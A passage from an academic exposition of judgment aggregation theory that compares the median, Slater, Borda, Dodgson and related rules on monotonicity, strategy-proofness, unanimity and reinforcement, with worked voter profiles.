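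A voter can make a larger change as a series of swaps, but the axiom protects each comparison only during the swap that reverses it. Suppose a voter moves from bac to cab by way of abc and acb. The first swap adds a vote for aPb, so it cannot cause the group to drop aPb. The other two swaps move c up, and the axiom does not prevent them from causing the group to drop aPb.

Single-judgment monotonicity applies in even fewer cases on some other agendas. On the conjunction agenda, no judge can switch to accepting "p and q" without also changing a judgment on p or q, so the axiom never applies to the conjunction. On the agenda with p, q and "p if and only if q", each judge must accept an odd number of propositions, so nobody can change only one judgment. The axiom therefore requires nothing on this agenda, and the parity rule satisfies it trivially.

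Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, use a definition from Dietrich and List that closes this gap. It lets the one voter who switches to accepting p change other judgments at the same time. The parity rule violates this version. If one of three voters accepts p and a second starts to accept p while dropping q, support for p rises from one to two and the group switches from accepting p to rejecting it.

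### Why most rules pass

Lang and colleagues prove that the Condorcet set, Slater, median, ranked agenda, leximax and Young rules satisfy single-judgment monotonicity on every agenda. The argument is shortest for the median rule, which returns the rational judgment sets with the greatest total support. When one voter switches from rejecting p to accepting it and changes no other judgment, support for p rises by one, support for its negation falls by one, and all other support stays the same. Every judgment set that contains p therefore gains one point, and every other judgment set loses one. If all the winning sets contained p before the switch, the sets without p were already behind and fall further behind, so all the winning sets still contain p.

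The median rule thus does more than the axiom requires. If sets with and without p were tied for first place, the switch breaks the tie in favour of p. The Slater rule's outcome may not change, since one extra vote often leaves the majority set unchanged.

The proofs for the Condorcet set, Slater, ranked agenda and leximax rules follow the same pattern. Each rule ranks the rational judgment sets and returns those that no other set beats. If a set containing p beats another set, an extra vote for p never reverses that result, and it does not change comparisons between two sets that agree on p. So if every returned set contained p, the extra vote adds no new sets to the output, though it may remove some of the old ones.

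The Young rule needs its own argument because it compares groups of remaining voters. Suppose that, after the switch, some group of voters has a majority set that is compatible with rejecting p. The same group's majority set was also compatible with rejecting p before the switch. But every largest group with a consistent majority set led to p before the switch, so this group must be smaller than those. The largest groups remain consistent after the switch and still lead to p, so the smaller group cannot affect the result.

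### Reversal scoring

Reversal scoring violates single-judgment monotonicity in general, but satisfies it on rankings, where it is the Borda rule. Suppose a voter moves x from just below y to just above it. Then x gains one Borda point, y loses one, and nobody else's points change. If every returned ranking placed x above y before the move, x already had more points than y. Its lead grows by two, so every returned ranking still places x above y.

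A reversal score counts the changes needed to reject a proposition, so a swap that puts x above y also affects the scores of propositions that the voter has not reconsidered. For each alternative z below both x and y, the score of xPz rises by one and that of yPz falls by one. For each z above both, the score of zPx falls and that of zPy rises. Rankings are special because all these side effects help x or hurt y, so none of them works against xPy.

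On other agendas, the side effects can outweigh the extra vote. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with 14 issues and two voters. At first, one voter accepts propositions p1 to p14 and the other rejects them all. The first voter then switches to rejecting p1. The table gives the total scores from both voters for accepting and rejecting each proposition.

| Propositions | Accept, before | Reject, before | Accept, after | Reject, after |
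|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| p2 to p6, each | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p7 to p10, each | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| p11 to p14, each | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Before the switch, four judgment sets tie for first place with 29 points. Each rejects p1 and one of p7 to p10 and accepts everything else. A fifth set, which accepts only p1, p12, p13 and p14, has 25 points. After the switch, the four sets fall to 26 points and the fifth rises to 27. The group now accepts p1, although the number of voters who accept p1 has fallen from one to zero.

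The scores change because the first voter's nearest alternatives have changed. The only judgment sets close to the voter's original position that reject p11 to p14 accept p1. Once the voter rejects p1, moving to one of these sets takes three reversals instead of two, so the scores of p11 to p14 rise. The nearby sets that reject one of p2 to p10 also reject p1, so moving to them now takes one reversal instead of two. Rejecting p1 therefore raises the scores of some unrelated judgments and lowers those of others, and on this agenda the combined effect favours a set that contains p1.

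Lang and colleagues leave open which interesting agendas, besides the preference agenda, keep reversal scoring monotonic. The conjunction agenda also does. If a judge who rejected everything now accepts p, the two judgment sets that contain p gain one point each, the set in which only q is accepted loses two, and the set in which everything is rejected loses one. The reverse switch has the opposite effect, and the same holds for q. A judge can't change the judgment on the conjunction without also changing p or q, so the axiom covers no other cases.

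### Minimal profile change

The minimal profile change rule, which repairs an inconsistent majority set with as few reversals as possible, can also violate single-judgment monotonicity. Lang and colleagues show this on an agenda with 16 issues and nine rational judgment sets, using three voters, two of whom accept p1.

The smallest change that makes the majority set consistent has the third voter reverse five judgments, and the result accepts p1. The next smallest takes six reversals, three by each of the other two voters, and the result rejects p1. If the third voter switches to accepting p1, the first change also takes six reversals, because it requires this voter to reject p1. The second still takes six, so the rule returns both results. Although all three voters now accept p1, it is no longer in every result.

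This failure is milder than reversal scoring's, because the rule only adds a tied result that rejects p1. A group that breaks ties could still end up rejecting p1.

The counterexample doesn't use rankings, and no counterexample exists for rankings of three alternatives, because the rule then coincides with the median rule. Both rules follow the majority set when it is consistent, so they could differ only on cycles. Suppose majorities accept aPb, bPc and cPa. To overturn cPa, enough voters must reverse it that it loses its majority. A voter with cab or bca can do this with one reversal, while a voter with cba needs at least two. But a majority accepts aPb, so fewer than half of the voters have the ranking cba, and there are always enough others. The number of reversals needed to overturn a majority therefore depends only on its size, and the rule overturns the smallest one, just like the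 median rule.

With four or more alternatives, the cost can also depend on how far apart voters place the two alternatives. Lang and colleagues give neither a proof nor a counterexample for these cases, so it seems to be open whether the rule satisfies single-judgment monotonicity on every preference agenda. The rule violates winner monotonicity on rankings of four alternatives.

### When a winner moves up

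In voting theory, monotonicity usually means that a winning alternative must still win if a voter moves it up and keeps the others in the same order. Single-judgment monotonicity does not imply this. When x overtakes y in one voter's ranking, the axiom ensures that xPy stays in the result if it was already there, but x may no longer rank above a third alternative.

Most of the rules above satisfy winner monotonicity. Lang and colleagues' proof shows that if a proposition is in every judgment set returned by the Condorcet set, Slater, median, ranked agenda or leximax rule, an extra vote for it adds no judgment sets. If x is first in every returned ranking, then xPy is in all of them, so an extra vote for xPy adds no rankings and x is still first in those that remain. The Borda rule also satisfies winner monotonicity, because moving an alternative up adds to its points and takes points from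 those it overtakes.

The Dodgson rule is a well-known exception. It chooses the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives in voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. In this example with 43 voters, the only change is that five voters move a from second place to first:

| Voters | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | cadb | cadb |
| 9 | bdca | bdca |
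| 9 | abdc | abdc |
| 5 | acbd | acbd |
| 5 | bacd | abcd |

Before the change, a beats b by 29 votes to 14, b beats c by 23 to 20, c beats a by 24 to 19, and all three beat d. To become the Condorcet winner, a needs three more votes against c, and three of the cadb voters can supply them with one swap each. Although c needs only two more votes against b, every voter who ranks b above c places another alternative between them, so each vote takes two swaps and c needs four. Since b needs eight swaps and d needs many more, a wins with three.

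When the five bacd voters move a to the top, b and c become neighbours in their rankings, so c can overtake b with one swap per voter. Now c needs only two swaps while a still needs three, so c wins.

The minimal profile change rule fails on the same profile. Before the change, it breaks the cycle among a, b and c by reversing three individual judgments on a and c, which gives the ranking abcd. After a gains support, it can instead reverse two judgments on b and c, which gives cabd. Both rankings contain aPb, so this is consistent with single-judgment monotonicity, but the added support has moved a from first place to second.

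The two rules agree here, but their requirements differ. The Dodgson rule requires only an alternative that beats all the others, whereas the minimal profile change rule with the transitivity constraint also requires that no cycle remain among the losers. The winner constraint drops that requirement, but it also no longer requires voters' judgments to form rankings after the reversals. An abdc voter can then reverse bPc alone, since a still beats everything else. In the original profile, c can then become the Condorcet winner with two reversals, so the rule would choose c where Dodgson chooses a.

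### Adopting the group's ranking

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) defines a related axiom for whole judgment sets, *set monotonicity*, which requires the result to stay the same if a voter replaces their own judgment set with the group's. It would be odd if agreeing with the group could change its decision.

The median rule satisfies this axiom. If a voter disagrees with the group's ranking on d comparisons and then adopts it, the total distance between that ranking and the voters falls by d. No other ranking's total distance can fall by more, because the voter has changed only d comparisons.

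The Borda rule violates set monotonicity on the preference agenda. Suppose two voters have the ranking bacd and a third has acdb. The points are 7 for a, 6 for b, 4 for c and 1 for d, so the group's ranking is abcd. If the third voter adopts this ranking, b gains two points and overtakes a by 8 to 7, so the group's ranking becomes bacd.

This is consistent with the Borda rule's success with single judgments. The third voter moves b up two places, past d and then c, and the group still accepts bPd and bPc. But it no longer accepts aPb, which the voter accepted throughout. On the preference agenda, changing a few comparisons can therefore make the group stop accepting another comparison that kept all its supporters.

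### Voters who abstain

If voters may leave some issues undecided, a proposition can also gain support when someone who had no opinion starts to accept it. Terzopoulou (2021), in *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions*, shows that this can cause monotonicity to fail even for rules that only count votes on each issue, when the quota depends on how many voters judge the issue.

In Terzopoulou's example, one acceptance is enough when two voters judge a proposition, but all three must accept it when three voters do. If one voter accepts it and another rejects it, the group accepts it. If a third voter then joins and also accepts it, the group rejects it, because it now needs three acceptances and has only two.

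The example depends on a quota that rises by two when one more voter takes a position. Terzopoulou proves that such a rule avoids these failures if the quota never falls and rises by at most one when another voter judges the issue. A simple majority of those who judge the issue meets both conditions, as does a fixed number of required acceptances. A rule that requires a fixed lead of acceptances over rejections is also monotonic, since a new acceptance always increases the lead.

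The failures therefore come from unusual quotas, not from incomplete judgments as such. They can affect elections in which some voters do not compare every pair of alternatives, but they are unrelated to transitivity.

### Without "all else unchanged"

The axiom that Eckert and Herzberg call *isotonicity* drops the condition that voters' other judgments stay the same. It requires that if the group accepts p in one profile, and everyone who accepts p there also accepts it in a second profile, then the group must accept p in the second profile too. Eckert and Herzberg point out that this is the direct counterpart of what preference aggregation theorists call monotonicity, so a claim that monotonicity fails for rankings may refer to this much stronger axiom.

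The median rule violates isotonicity with 13 voters and three alternatives. At first seven voters have the ranking abc and six have bac. The majority set is abc, so the group accepts aPb. Then the voters change their rankings as follows:

| Voters | Before | After | Accept aPb before? | Accept aPb after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | abc | abc | yes | yes |
| 3 | abc | cab | yes | yes |
| 1 | bac | cab | no | yes |
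| 5 | bac | bca | no | no |

All seven original supporters of aPb still accept it, and an eighth has joined them. But nine voters now accept bPc and nine accept cPa, so the three majorities form a cycle. The median rule drops the smallest majority, the one for aPb. The ranking bca wins with total support of 23, against 21 each for abc and cab, so the group now places b above a.

The other rules also fail here. The result of the Borda, ranked agenda, leximax, Young and minimal profile change rules also changes from abc to bca. The Condorcet set and Slater rules return abc, bca and cab after the change, so aPb is no longer in every result.

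The reversal is a failure of independence, because the group's judgment on a and b changes when voters move c, not because aPb gained a vote. If the voter who moved from bac to cab had chosen bca instead, the same seven voters would accept aPb before and after. Ten would then accept bPc and nine would accept cPa, and the median rule would still return bca.

Isotonicity implies independence. If the same voters accept p in two profiles, isotonicity applies from each profile to the other, so the rule must accept p in both or in neither. Eckert and Herzberg show that isotonicity is equivalent to independence together with the requirement that an accepted proposition remain accepted whenever its set of supporters grows.

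By Arrow's theorem, dictatorships are therefore the only isotonic rules for three or more alternatives that preserve unanimity and always return a ranking.

Eckert and Herzberg also give an equivalent condition called *individual responsiveness*, under which the group may go from not accepting p to accepting it only if at least one voter does the same. They call this "extremely natural" but also quite strong. For rankings, the condition prevents a group from reconsidering how it ranks a and b when voters change their minds only about c, even if those changes create a cycle that the group must break somewhere.

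The differences between the versions matter less for rules that satisfy independence. Eckert and Herzberg prove that isotonicity is then equivalent to the version in which one voter switches to accepting p and may change other judgments. On the preference agenda, even single-judgment monotonicity is enough to imply both. Independence lets us place x and y next to each other in every ranking without affecting the group's judgment on them, and any voter can then switch to xPy without changing any other judgment. Most early theorems in judgment aggregation concerned rules with independence, so one word could cover all these axioms. The differences matter for rules such as the median rule, which satisfies single-judgment monotonicity but not independence.

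### Strategy-proofness

A group also needs isotonicity to exclude a certain kind of strategic voting. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a voter who disagrees with the group about some proposition could change the group's judgment on it by submitting false judgments. They distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive, since a voter may have no reason to manipulate if doing so also affects other issues.

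An isotonic rule gives voters no such opportunity. If a voter accepts p and the group does not, the voter's honest vote already supports p. A false vote can only shrink the set of p's supporters or leave it unchanged, so it cannot lead the group to accept p. The same reasoning applies to a voter who wants the group to drop p.

Conversely, a rule that is not isotonic can be manipulated. For such a rule, there are two profiles where everyone who accepts p in the first also accepts it in the second, but the group accepts p only in the first. If we change the voters' judgment sets one at a time from the first profile to the second, at some step the group stops accepting p, although the voter who changed did not withdraw support for it. If this voter accepts p after the step, they could get it accepted by submitting their earlier judgments. If they reject p both before and after, they could get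 it dropped by submitting the later ones.

The seven-voter profile with three abc, two bca and two cab shows such an opportunity under the median rule, which returns abc. A bca voter who wants the group to accept cPa can falsely report cba, which reduces support for bPc from five to four, the same as for cPa. The rule then returns both abc and cab. If the group breaks the tie in favour of cab, the voter gets cPa but also cPb, which they reject. The voter disagrees with the group on two of the three pairs whether or not they vote honestly.

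Whether this voter has an incentive to lie depends on which comparisons matter most to them. Dietrich and List prove that non-manipulability is equivalent to strategy-proofness in the usual game-theoretic sense if voters want the group's judgments to match their own. Their condition allows for voters who care about some propositions more than others, so a rule that satisfies it must give even a voter who cares mainly about cPa no incentive to lie. For a large class of agendas, they derive an impossibility theorem similar to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's, which states that no reasonable deterministic rule for choosing a single winner is strategy-proof.

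On other agendas, a procedure can be strategy-proof under weaker assumptions about voters' goals. In the doctrinal paradox, the judge who accepts only p can falsely reject it to stop the premise-based procedure from finding the defendant liable. Dietrich and List call judges "outcome-oriented" if they care about the verdict and "reason-oriented" if they care about the premises. The procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented judges, who would not give up a correct judgment on p to change the verdict. Rankings have no fixed premises, so this solution does not directly apply to them.

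### Strategy-proof ranking rules

Recent work on rankings assumes instead that voters prefer one group ranking to another if it disagrees with their own on fewer pairs. Under this *Kemeny-strategy-proofness*, the bca voter above gains nothing, because both rankings disagree with theirs on two pairs.

With three alternatives, this is enough to avoid the impossibility. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, construct several such rules that treat voters alike and respect every unanimous comparison. The Kemeny rule with suitable tie-breaking is another. They also used a computer to find a rule for four alternatives and two voters.

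Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, shows that this success largely ends there:

| Alternatives | Is there a strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and respects unanimous comparisons? |
|---|---|
| 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes for two voters, no if the number of voters is a multiple of four |
| 5 or more | No if the number of voters is even |

Lederer encoded the smallest cases as logical formulas and used a computer to show that no rule satisfies them. An inductive argument then extends the result to larger groups. A written proof of one of the smallest cases takes more than 20 pages, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked the whole theorem. Lederer also proved by hand that, with at least four alternatives and enough voters, no strategy-proof rule can always return the majority set when that set is a ranking.

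More rules are possible if voters need not be treated alike. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe "semi-dictator" rules, which give one voter far more influence than the others but not complete control. These rules are strategy-proof for any number of alternatives, respect unanimous comparisons and treat all alternatives alike. Isotonicity would exclude them, leaving only full dictatorships.

The assumption about voters' preferences is open to objection. Athanasoglou and colleagues discuss a professor who ranks three job candidates abc, in a department that will hire the highest-ranked candidate who turns out to be available. The rankings bac and acb each differ from the professor's on one pair, so by the usual count they are equally good. But if all three candidates are available, the department hires b under bac and a under acb, and the professor prefers a. The impossibility returns once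 voters may differ in how they compare such rankings. Athanasoglou and colleagues cite Bonkoungou's theorem that, under very weak assumptions about these preferences, only dictatorships are strategy-proof and treat all alternatives alike.

The Kemeny rule does satisfy a weaker condition for any number of alternatives, as Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proved. A voter can never, by lying, obtain a ranking that agrees with their true preferences on every pair where the honest result does and on other pairs too. Such a ranking would differ from the honest result only on pairs where it matches the voter's preferences, so an honest vote already gives it the greatest possible advantage. The honest result wins anyway, so with a fixed order for breaking ties, no lie can make the other ranking win.

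Larger gains are possible when a voter gives up some agreements to obtain others. To measure them, Lederer divides the number of pairs on which a voter agrees with the group after lying by the number after voting honestly. With ten alternatives, the worst-case ratio for the Kemeny rule is between 35 and 45, so in the worst case a voter who would agree with the group on only one of the 45 pairs can raise this to at least 35. The ratio for the Borda rule has no upper limit, because a voter who would agree with the group on no pairs after voting honestly can obtain some agreement by lying. Lederer's *Minimal Compromise rule*, which orders alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them, has a ratio of only eight.

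## Unanimity: when a comparison everyone accepts is rejected

It seems obvious that a group should accept any proposition that every voter accepts. On the preference agenda, this requirement is the Pareto principle. Unlike unanimity preservation, it applies even when the voters disagree about other comparisons.

Some rules can return several judgment sets, and a judgment that every voter accepts may appear in only some of them. Lang and colleagues therefore define two versions of the unanimity axiom. When every voter accepts p, *weak unanimity* requires at least one of the returned sets to contain p, and *strong unanimity* requires all of them to. If a rule satisfies only the weak version, a group that breaks ties at random can still reject p.

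### Three voters and four alternatives

The Condorcet set rule violates strong unanimity on rankings of four alternatives. Three voters are enough to show this:

| Comparison | abcd | dabc | cdab | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aPb | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| bPc | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| cPd | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| dPa | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| aPc | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| dPb | no | yes | yes | 2 |

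These six comparisons make up the majority set, and the first four form a cycle. The comparisons bPc, cPd and dPa are consistent and determine the ranking bcda, which contradicts the other three. They are therefore a maximal consistent part of the majority set, so the rule returns bcda, which ranks b first and a last although every voter prefers a to b.

The rule also returns abcd, acdb, cdab and dabc, all of which rank a above b, so it satisfies weak unanimity here. It does so on every agenda, because if everyone accepts p, we can start with p and keep adding majority propositions as long as the set stays consistent. The resulting set contains p and is a maximal consistent subset of the majority set.

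### How the order of votes can override everyone

A group that votes on one issue at a time can arrive at bcda without considering any other ranking. Suppose it votes first on b and c, then c and d, then d and a. It accepts bPc, cPd and dPa, each by two votes to one. These imply bPa, so the group is committed to ranking b above a before it has voted on that pair.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, proved that this connection is general. If no issue is tied, the judgment sets that a group can reach by majority votes on the issues in some order are exactly those that the Condorcet set rule returns. Someone may choose the order strategically, or issues may simply come up over time, with earlier decisions restricting later ones.

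Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) determined in *Unanimity Overruled* when the order of votes can override a unanimous judgment. Every order respects unanimity on every profile if and only if every minimal inconsistent set has at most three members.

A minimal inconsistent set with at least four members can lead a group to reject a proposition that everyone accepts. Suppose there are three voters, and each rejects a different one of the first three members and accepts everything else in the set. If the group votes on the fourth member last, majorities have already accepted all the others, so the group must reject the fourth to stay consistent, even though every voter accepts it. The profile above applies this construction to the cycle {bPc, cPd, dPa, aPb}.

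If no minimal inconsistent set has more than three members, the group never rejects a proposition p that everyone accepts. If it did, p would conflict with one or two majority judgments that the group has kept. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter would accept those judgments and could not consistently accept p, contradicting the assumption that everyone does.

On the preference agenda, the largest minimal inconsistent set is a cycle through all the alternatives, so the agenda is safe with three alternatives but not with four. Lang and colleagues restate the theorem with a limit of three members instead of four, but cycles of length three show that this is too strict. The cabinet's budget agenda and the conjunction agenda are also safe, since their largest minimal inconsistent sets have three members. On these safe agendas, the Slater and median rules also satisfy strong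 unanimity, because they return only judgment sets that the Condorcet set rule returns.

Unanimity is easier to violate when a group elects a committee. Suppose three voters must elect two of five candidates, and they support {1, 5}, {2, 5} and {3, 5}. If they vote on candidates 1, 2 and 3 first, they reject each by two votes to one. Only 4 and 5 are left for the two seats, so the group elects candidate 4, whom nobody supports.

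### Voting orders that protect unanimous comparisons

For rankings, a group can prevent these failures by choosing the order of votes in advance. Suppose everyone ranks x above y. Any voter who ranks y above a third alternative z then also ranks x above z, so xPz has at least as much support as yPz. Similarly, zPy has at least as much support as zPx. If y beats z in a majority vote, x also beats z.

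Nehring and colleagues use this fact to find safe orders. The group lists the alternatives and compares the first one, z, with each of the others. Those that beat z go above it, and those that lose to z go below. The group then repeats the procedure within each of these two sets, always starting with the alternative listed first.

Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and the group compares each of the other alternatives with z. If z is neither x nor y, the group can never place y above z and x below it. It either places x above z and y below, or places both on the same side of z and separates them later. If z is x or y, the group votes on the two directly and accepts xPy.

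In the three-voter profile, starting with a or b gives dabc, starting with c gives abcd, and starting with d gives cdab. Whoever writes the list can still make a, c or d the winner, but not b.

Some agendas have no safe order. One is the agenda for electing two of five candidates, since we can relabel the candidates in the example above to fit any order of votes. Another is the agenda of a court that must decide whether three conditions p, q and s all hold. If the court votes on the conjunction last and each of three judges rejects a different condition, majorities accept all three conditions, which commits the court to a conjunction that every judge rejects.

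Voting on the conjunction earlier does not help. Suppose the court votes on s last. One judge accepts all three conditions, another rejects only p, and the third rejects only q. Majorities accept p and q but reject the conjunction of all three, so the court must reject s to stay consistent, although every judge accepts it. A cycle of four alternatives contains as many propositions as the minimal inconsistent set in this example, but for rankings a well-chosen voting order avoids the problem.

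### Why the Slater and median rules respect unanimous comparisons

The Slater and median rules cannot override a unanimous comparison, however many alternatives there are. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and consider any ranking that puts y above x. If we exchange the two and leave every other alternative in its place, the ranking changes in only two ways:

- It now accepts xPy instead of yPx.
- For each z between them, it now accepts xPz and zPy instead of yPz and zPx.

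The first change raises the ranking's total support by the number of voters, since everyone accepts xPy and nobody accepts yPx. The second change cannot lower the total, because xPz has at least as much support as yPz, and zPy at least as much as zPx. The new ranking therefore has more total support than the old one, so the median rule never returns a ranking with y above x.

The Slater rule counts majorities instead of votes, but the same exchange works. The new ranking gains the majority for xPy. Any majority for yPz implies one for xPz, and any majority for zPx implies one for zPy, so the new ranking agrees with more majority comparisons than the old one.

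In the example, exchanging a and b turns bcda into acdb, which keeps four majority comparisons instead of three and raises the total support from 8 to 11. Both rules return only dabc, which overrules only the majority for cPd and has a total support of 12.

The exchange does not remove bcda from the Condorcet set, because bcda keeps the majority comparisons bPc and dPa, which acdb lacks. The rule would exclude bcda only if another ranking kept all of bcda's majority comparisons and at least one more.

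For three alternatives, the minimal profile change rule also respects unanimity because it coincides with the median rule. The exchange argument does not show whether this holds for more alternatives, because the rule changes voters' rankings until their majorities are consistent, and exchanging two alternatives in some of those rankings could create a new cycle.

### An agenda where agreement is expensive

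The proof for rankings relies on exchanging two alternatives, which may not be possible in other agendas. Lang and colleagues use an agenda with a proposition p and several groups of three other propositions. Each group consists of "if p, then q or r", q, and r, with a different q and r in each group.

Suppose, for example, that three inspectors all believe that a tank has leaked (p). At each of several sites they judge whether the soil is contaminated (q), whether the groundwater is contaminated (r), and whether a leak would mean that at least one of them is. Their judgments are the same at every site:

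| Inspector | Leak? | If leak, then soil or groundwater? | Soil? | Groundwater? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | no |

At every site, the majority's judgments conflict. If there was a leak, and a leak would have contaminated the soil or the groundwater, then the soil and the groundwater cannot both be clean. If the group accepts p, that there was a leak, it must overrule at least one other majority judgment at each site. If it rejects p, it can follow the majority on everything else, because an implication counts as true when its condition is false.

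Let k be the number of sites. Three of the rules then compare these costs:

| Rule | What it counts | Cost of keeping p | Cost of rejecting p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | Majorities overruled | k | 1 | Tie with one site, rejects p with two or more |
| Minimal profile change | Individual judgments reversed | k | 2 | Tie with two sites, rejects p with three or more |
| Median | Total support lost | k | 3 | Tie with three sites, rejects p with four or more |

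The Slater rule counts the unanimous judgment as just one majority. Under the minimal profile change rule, rejecting p means reversing two of the three judgments on p, and inspectors 1 and 2 can each reject p without changing any other judgment. Keeping p requires only one reversal at each site, such as having inspector 2 also accept that the soil is contaminated.

Under the median rule, rejecting p loses three votes, and overruling a majority of two to one loses one. With three sites, the best results with and without p both have total support of 18, so the rule returns both kinds. It satisfies weak unanimity on this profile but violates strong unanimity. With four sites, the best result that keeps p has total support of 23 and the best that rejects it has 24, so the median rule violates weak unanimity too.

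### Giving priority to the largest majorities

These thresholds depend on how much weight a rule gives to large majorities. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) places the Slater, median and leximax rules in one family. The *margin* of a majority is its lead over the minority, divided by the number of voters. Each rule in the family assigns every margin a value that grows with the margin, and returns the judgment sets whose retained majorities have the greatest total value.

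One simple version raises every margin to a power d. When d = 1, this is the median rule. As d approaches zero, all majorities count almost equally and the results approach those of the Slater rule, although the limiting rule breaks some of Slater's ties. As d grows without bound, a larger majority outweighs any number of smaller ones, which gives leximax.

For the inspectors, the margin for p is 1 and every other margin is 1/3. Keeping p therefore costs $k/3^d$ and rejecting it costs 1, so the group rejects p if

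$$k > 3^d$$

With d = 2, it takes ten sites to override the inspectors' agreement. Raising d raises this threshold but never removes it, so for every finite d the rule violates unanimity on some agenda. But for rankings, the exchange argument shows that every rule in the family preserves unanimous comparisons, because the argument requires only that more support never counts for less.

Nehring and Pivato note that the less weight a rule gives to the size of majorities, the more easily several small majorities can overrule a large one, "possibly even unanimity". They see some appeal in giving extra weight to large majorities, since a single dissenter turns complete agreement into disagreement.

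Lang and colleagues prove that the ranked agenda, leximax and Young rules satisfy strong unanimity on every agenda. The ranked agenda rule processes unanimous propositions before all others. These cannot conflict, because each voter is consistent and accepts all of them, so the rule accepts every one. Leximax refines that rule, so it accepts them too. The Young rule removes voters, but those who remain still accept every unanimous proposition, so the rule does as well.

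These rules keep p no matter how many sites the inspectors examine. With 100 sites, the ranked agenda and leximax rules overrule 100 two-to-one majorities to preserve a single unanimous judgment.

### Reversal scoring

Reversal scoring coincides with the Borda rule on the preference agenda, where it respects unanimous comparisons, but it violates even weak unanimity on some other agendas. Lang and colleagues' counterexample has thirteen propositions, the first twelve divided into three blocks of four. Each of three voters accepts one block, a different one for each voter, along with the thirteenth proposition, and rejects the rest. The only other rational judgment set rejects all thirteen propositions. Reversal scoring selects that set, so it rejects the thirteenth proposition even though every voter accepts it.

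Three detectives may agree that a theft was an inside job but each suspect a different employee. For each suspect, two of the three detectives reject the accusation, but all three accept that an employee did it.

If a detective stops accepting even one of these propositions, the closest judgment set is the one that rejects everything. Reaching it takes five reversals, so each acceptance scores 5. To accept an accusation against a different employee, a detective must adopt a colleague's judgment set, which takes eight reversals, so each rejection scores 8.

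The set that rejects everything gets 16 points on each of the first twelve issues and none on the last, for a total of 192. Each detective's own judgment set gets 163, because it gets 15 more points for the unanimous conclusion but 11 fewer on each of the four accusations. The set that rejects everything therefore wins, although all three detectives accept the conclusion.

Rules that don't use distance-dependent scores can also fail this way. In this profile, the median rule rejects everything, by 24 to 23. The Slater rule does too, because rejecting everything overrules one majority instead of four.

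### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The detectives agree on a conclusion, but each bases it on accusations that the other two reject. Whether a group should respect such an agreement is disputed, and Mongin objects to the unanimity axiom because of cases like this.

The court with three conditions gives this objection some force. If each judge rejects a different condition, all three agree that the defendant is not liable, but each for a reason that the other two reject. Someone who thinks a court should first settle the reasons and then follow them could defend finding the defendant liable. The defendant could reply that no judge supports that verdict.

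If there is a fact of the matter, whether to overrule the unanimous verdict depends on how reliable the judges are. Suppose that each condition is as likely to be true as false before the vote, that the conditions are independent, and that each judge is right about each condition with probability c, independently of everything else. A condition accepted by two votes to one is then true with probability c, because one vote on each side cancels out. All three conditions hold with probability c³. With c = 0.9 this is 73%, and the evidence favours overruling the unanimous verdict. With c = 0.7 it is only 34%, and the unanimous verdict is more likely to be correct.

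The court can avoid the conflict by accepting a condition only if more than two thirds of the judges do. If all three conditions pass, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge accepts them all. This solution does not work for most decisions. Nehring shows in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that a group that derives its decision from its judgments on several criteria must sometimes override a unanimous view of the decision, unless it has a dictator or the decision depends on the criteria in a particularly simple way. Dietrich and Mongin (2010) find in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* that this tension depends on how the premises are connected.

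The inspectors' case is harder to judge because their judgment sets do not record which propositions are evidence for which. If they infer the leak from contamination at the sites, the majority's view that the sites are clean undermines their conclusion. If all three saw the tank leaking, their agreement is strong evidence of a leak, and the group should doubt its other judgments instead. The profile is the same in both cases, so an aggregation rule must give the same result for both.

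Even on rankings, a group may reasonably override some unanimous agreements. Dietrich considers an axiom that also protects agreements on propositions outside the agenda, if the voters' judgments imply them. The axiom is equivalent to requiring that the group always adopt one member's judgment set, though not always the same member's. Suppose three voters have the rankings axbc, bxca and cxab. They all think that x is second best, but x beats every other alternative by two votes to one. Both the Kemeny and Borda rules put x first. This seems a sensible compromise, since the voters disagree about which alternative is better than x.

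Overriding a comparison that is itself on the agenda is harder to justify. Voters can prefer a to b for conflicting reasons. Two neighbours may both prefer a trial to a settlement because each expects to win, and at least one of them must be wrong. But the preference agenda contains no propositions about who will win, so a rule that uses only rankings cannot override this agreement while respecting a well-founded one. In the result bcda, the group ranks b above a only because of the order in which it voted, not because of doubts about the voters' reasons, and all three voters would prefer a to win.

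## Merging electorates: reinforcement, homogeneity and following the majority

*Reinforcement* requires that if a rule's results for two separate electorates have at least one judgment set in common, the rule returns exactly those shared sets for the merged electorate. *Homogeneity* requires the result to stay the same when every voter is copied the same number of times. It follows from reinforcement, because an electorate and a copy of it always have the same result. *Majority preservation* requires a rule to return the majority set whenever that set is consistent. If tied votes leave some issues open, the rule must return every rational judgment set that extends the majority set.

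The median rule satisfies all three axioms on every agenda. It satisfies reinforcement because a judgment set's total support in the merged electorate is the sum of its totals in the two parts. A set that comes first in both parts therefore comes first overall, ahead of any set that falls short in either part. As Lang and colleagues note, the same argument works for every scoring rule, including reversal scoring.

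### A voter who makes no difference

The Slater rule violates reinforcement with three alternatives and seven voters. Among the first six voters, two each have the rankings abc, bca and cab. The comparisons aPb, bPc and cPa each win by four votes to two, so the majorities form a cycle and the rule returns abc, bca and cab. The seventh voter has the ranking abc, so the rule returns abc for this voter alone. The two results have only abc in common, so reinforcement requires the merged electorate to return only abc.

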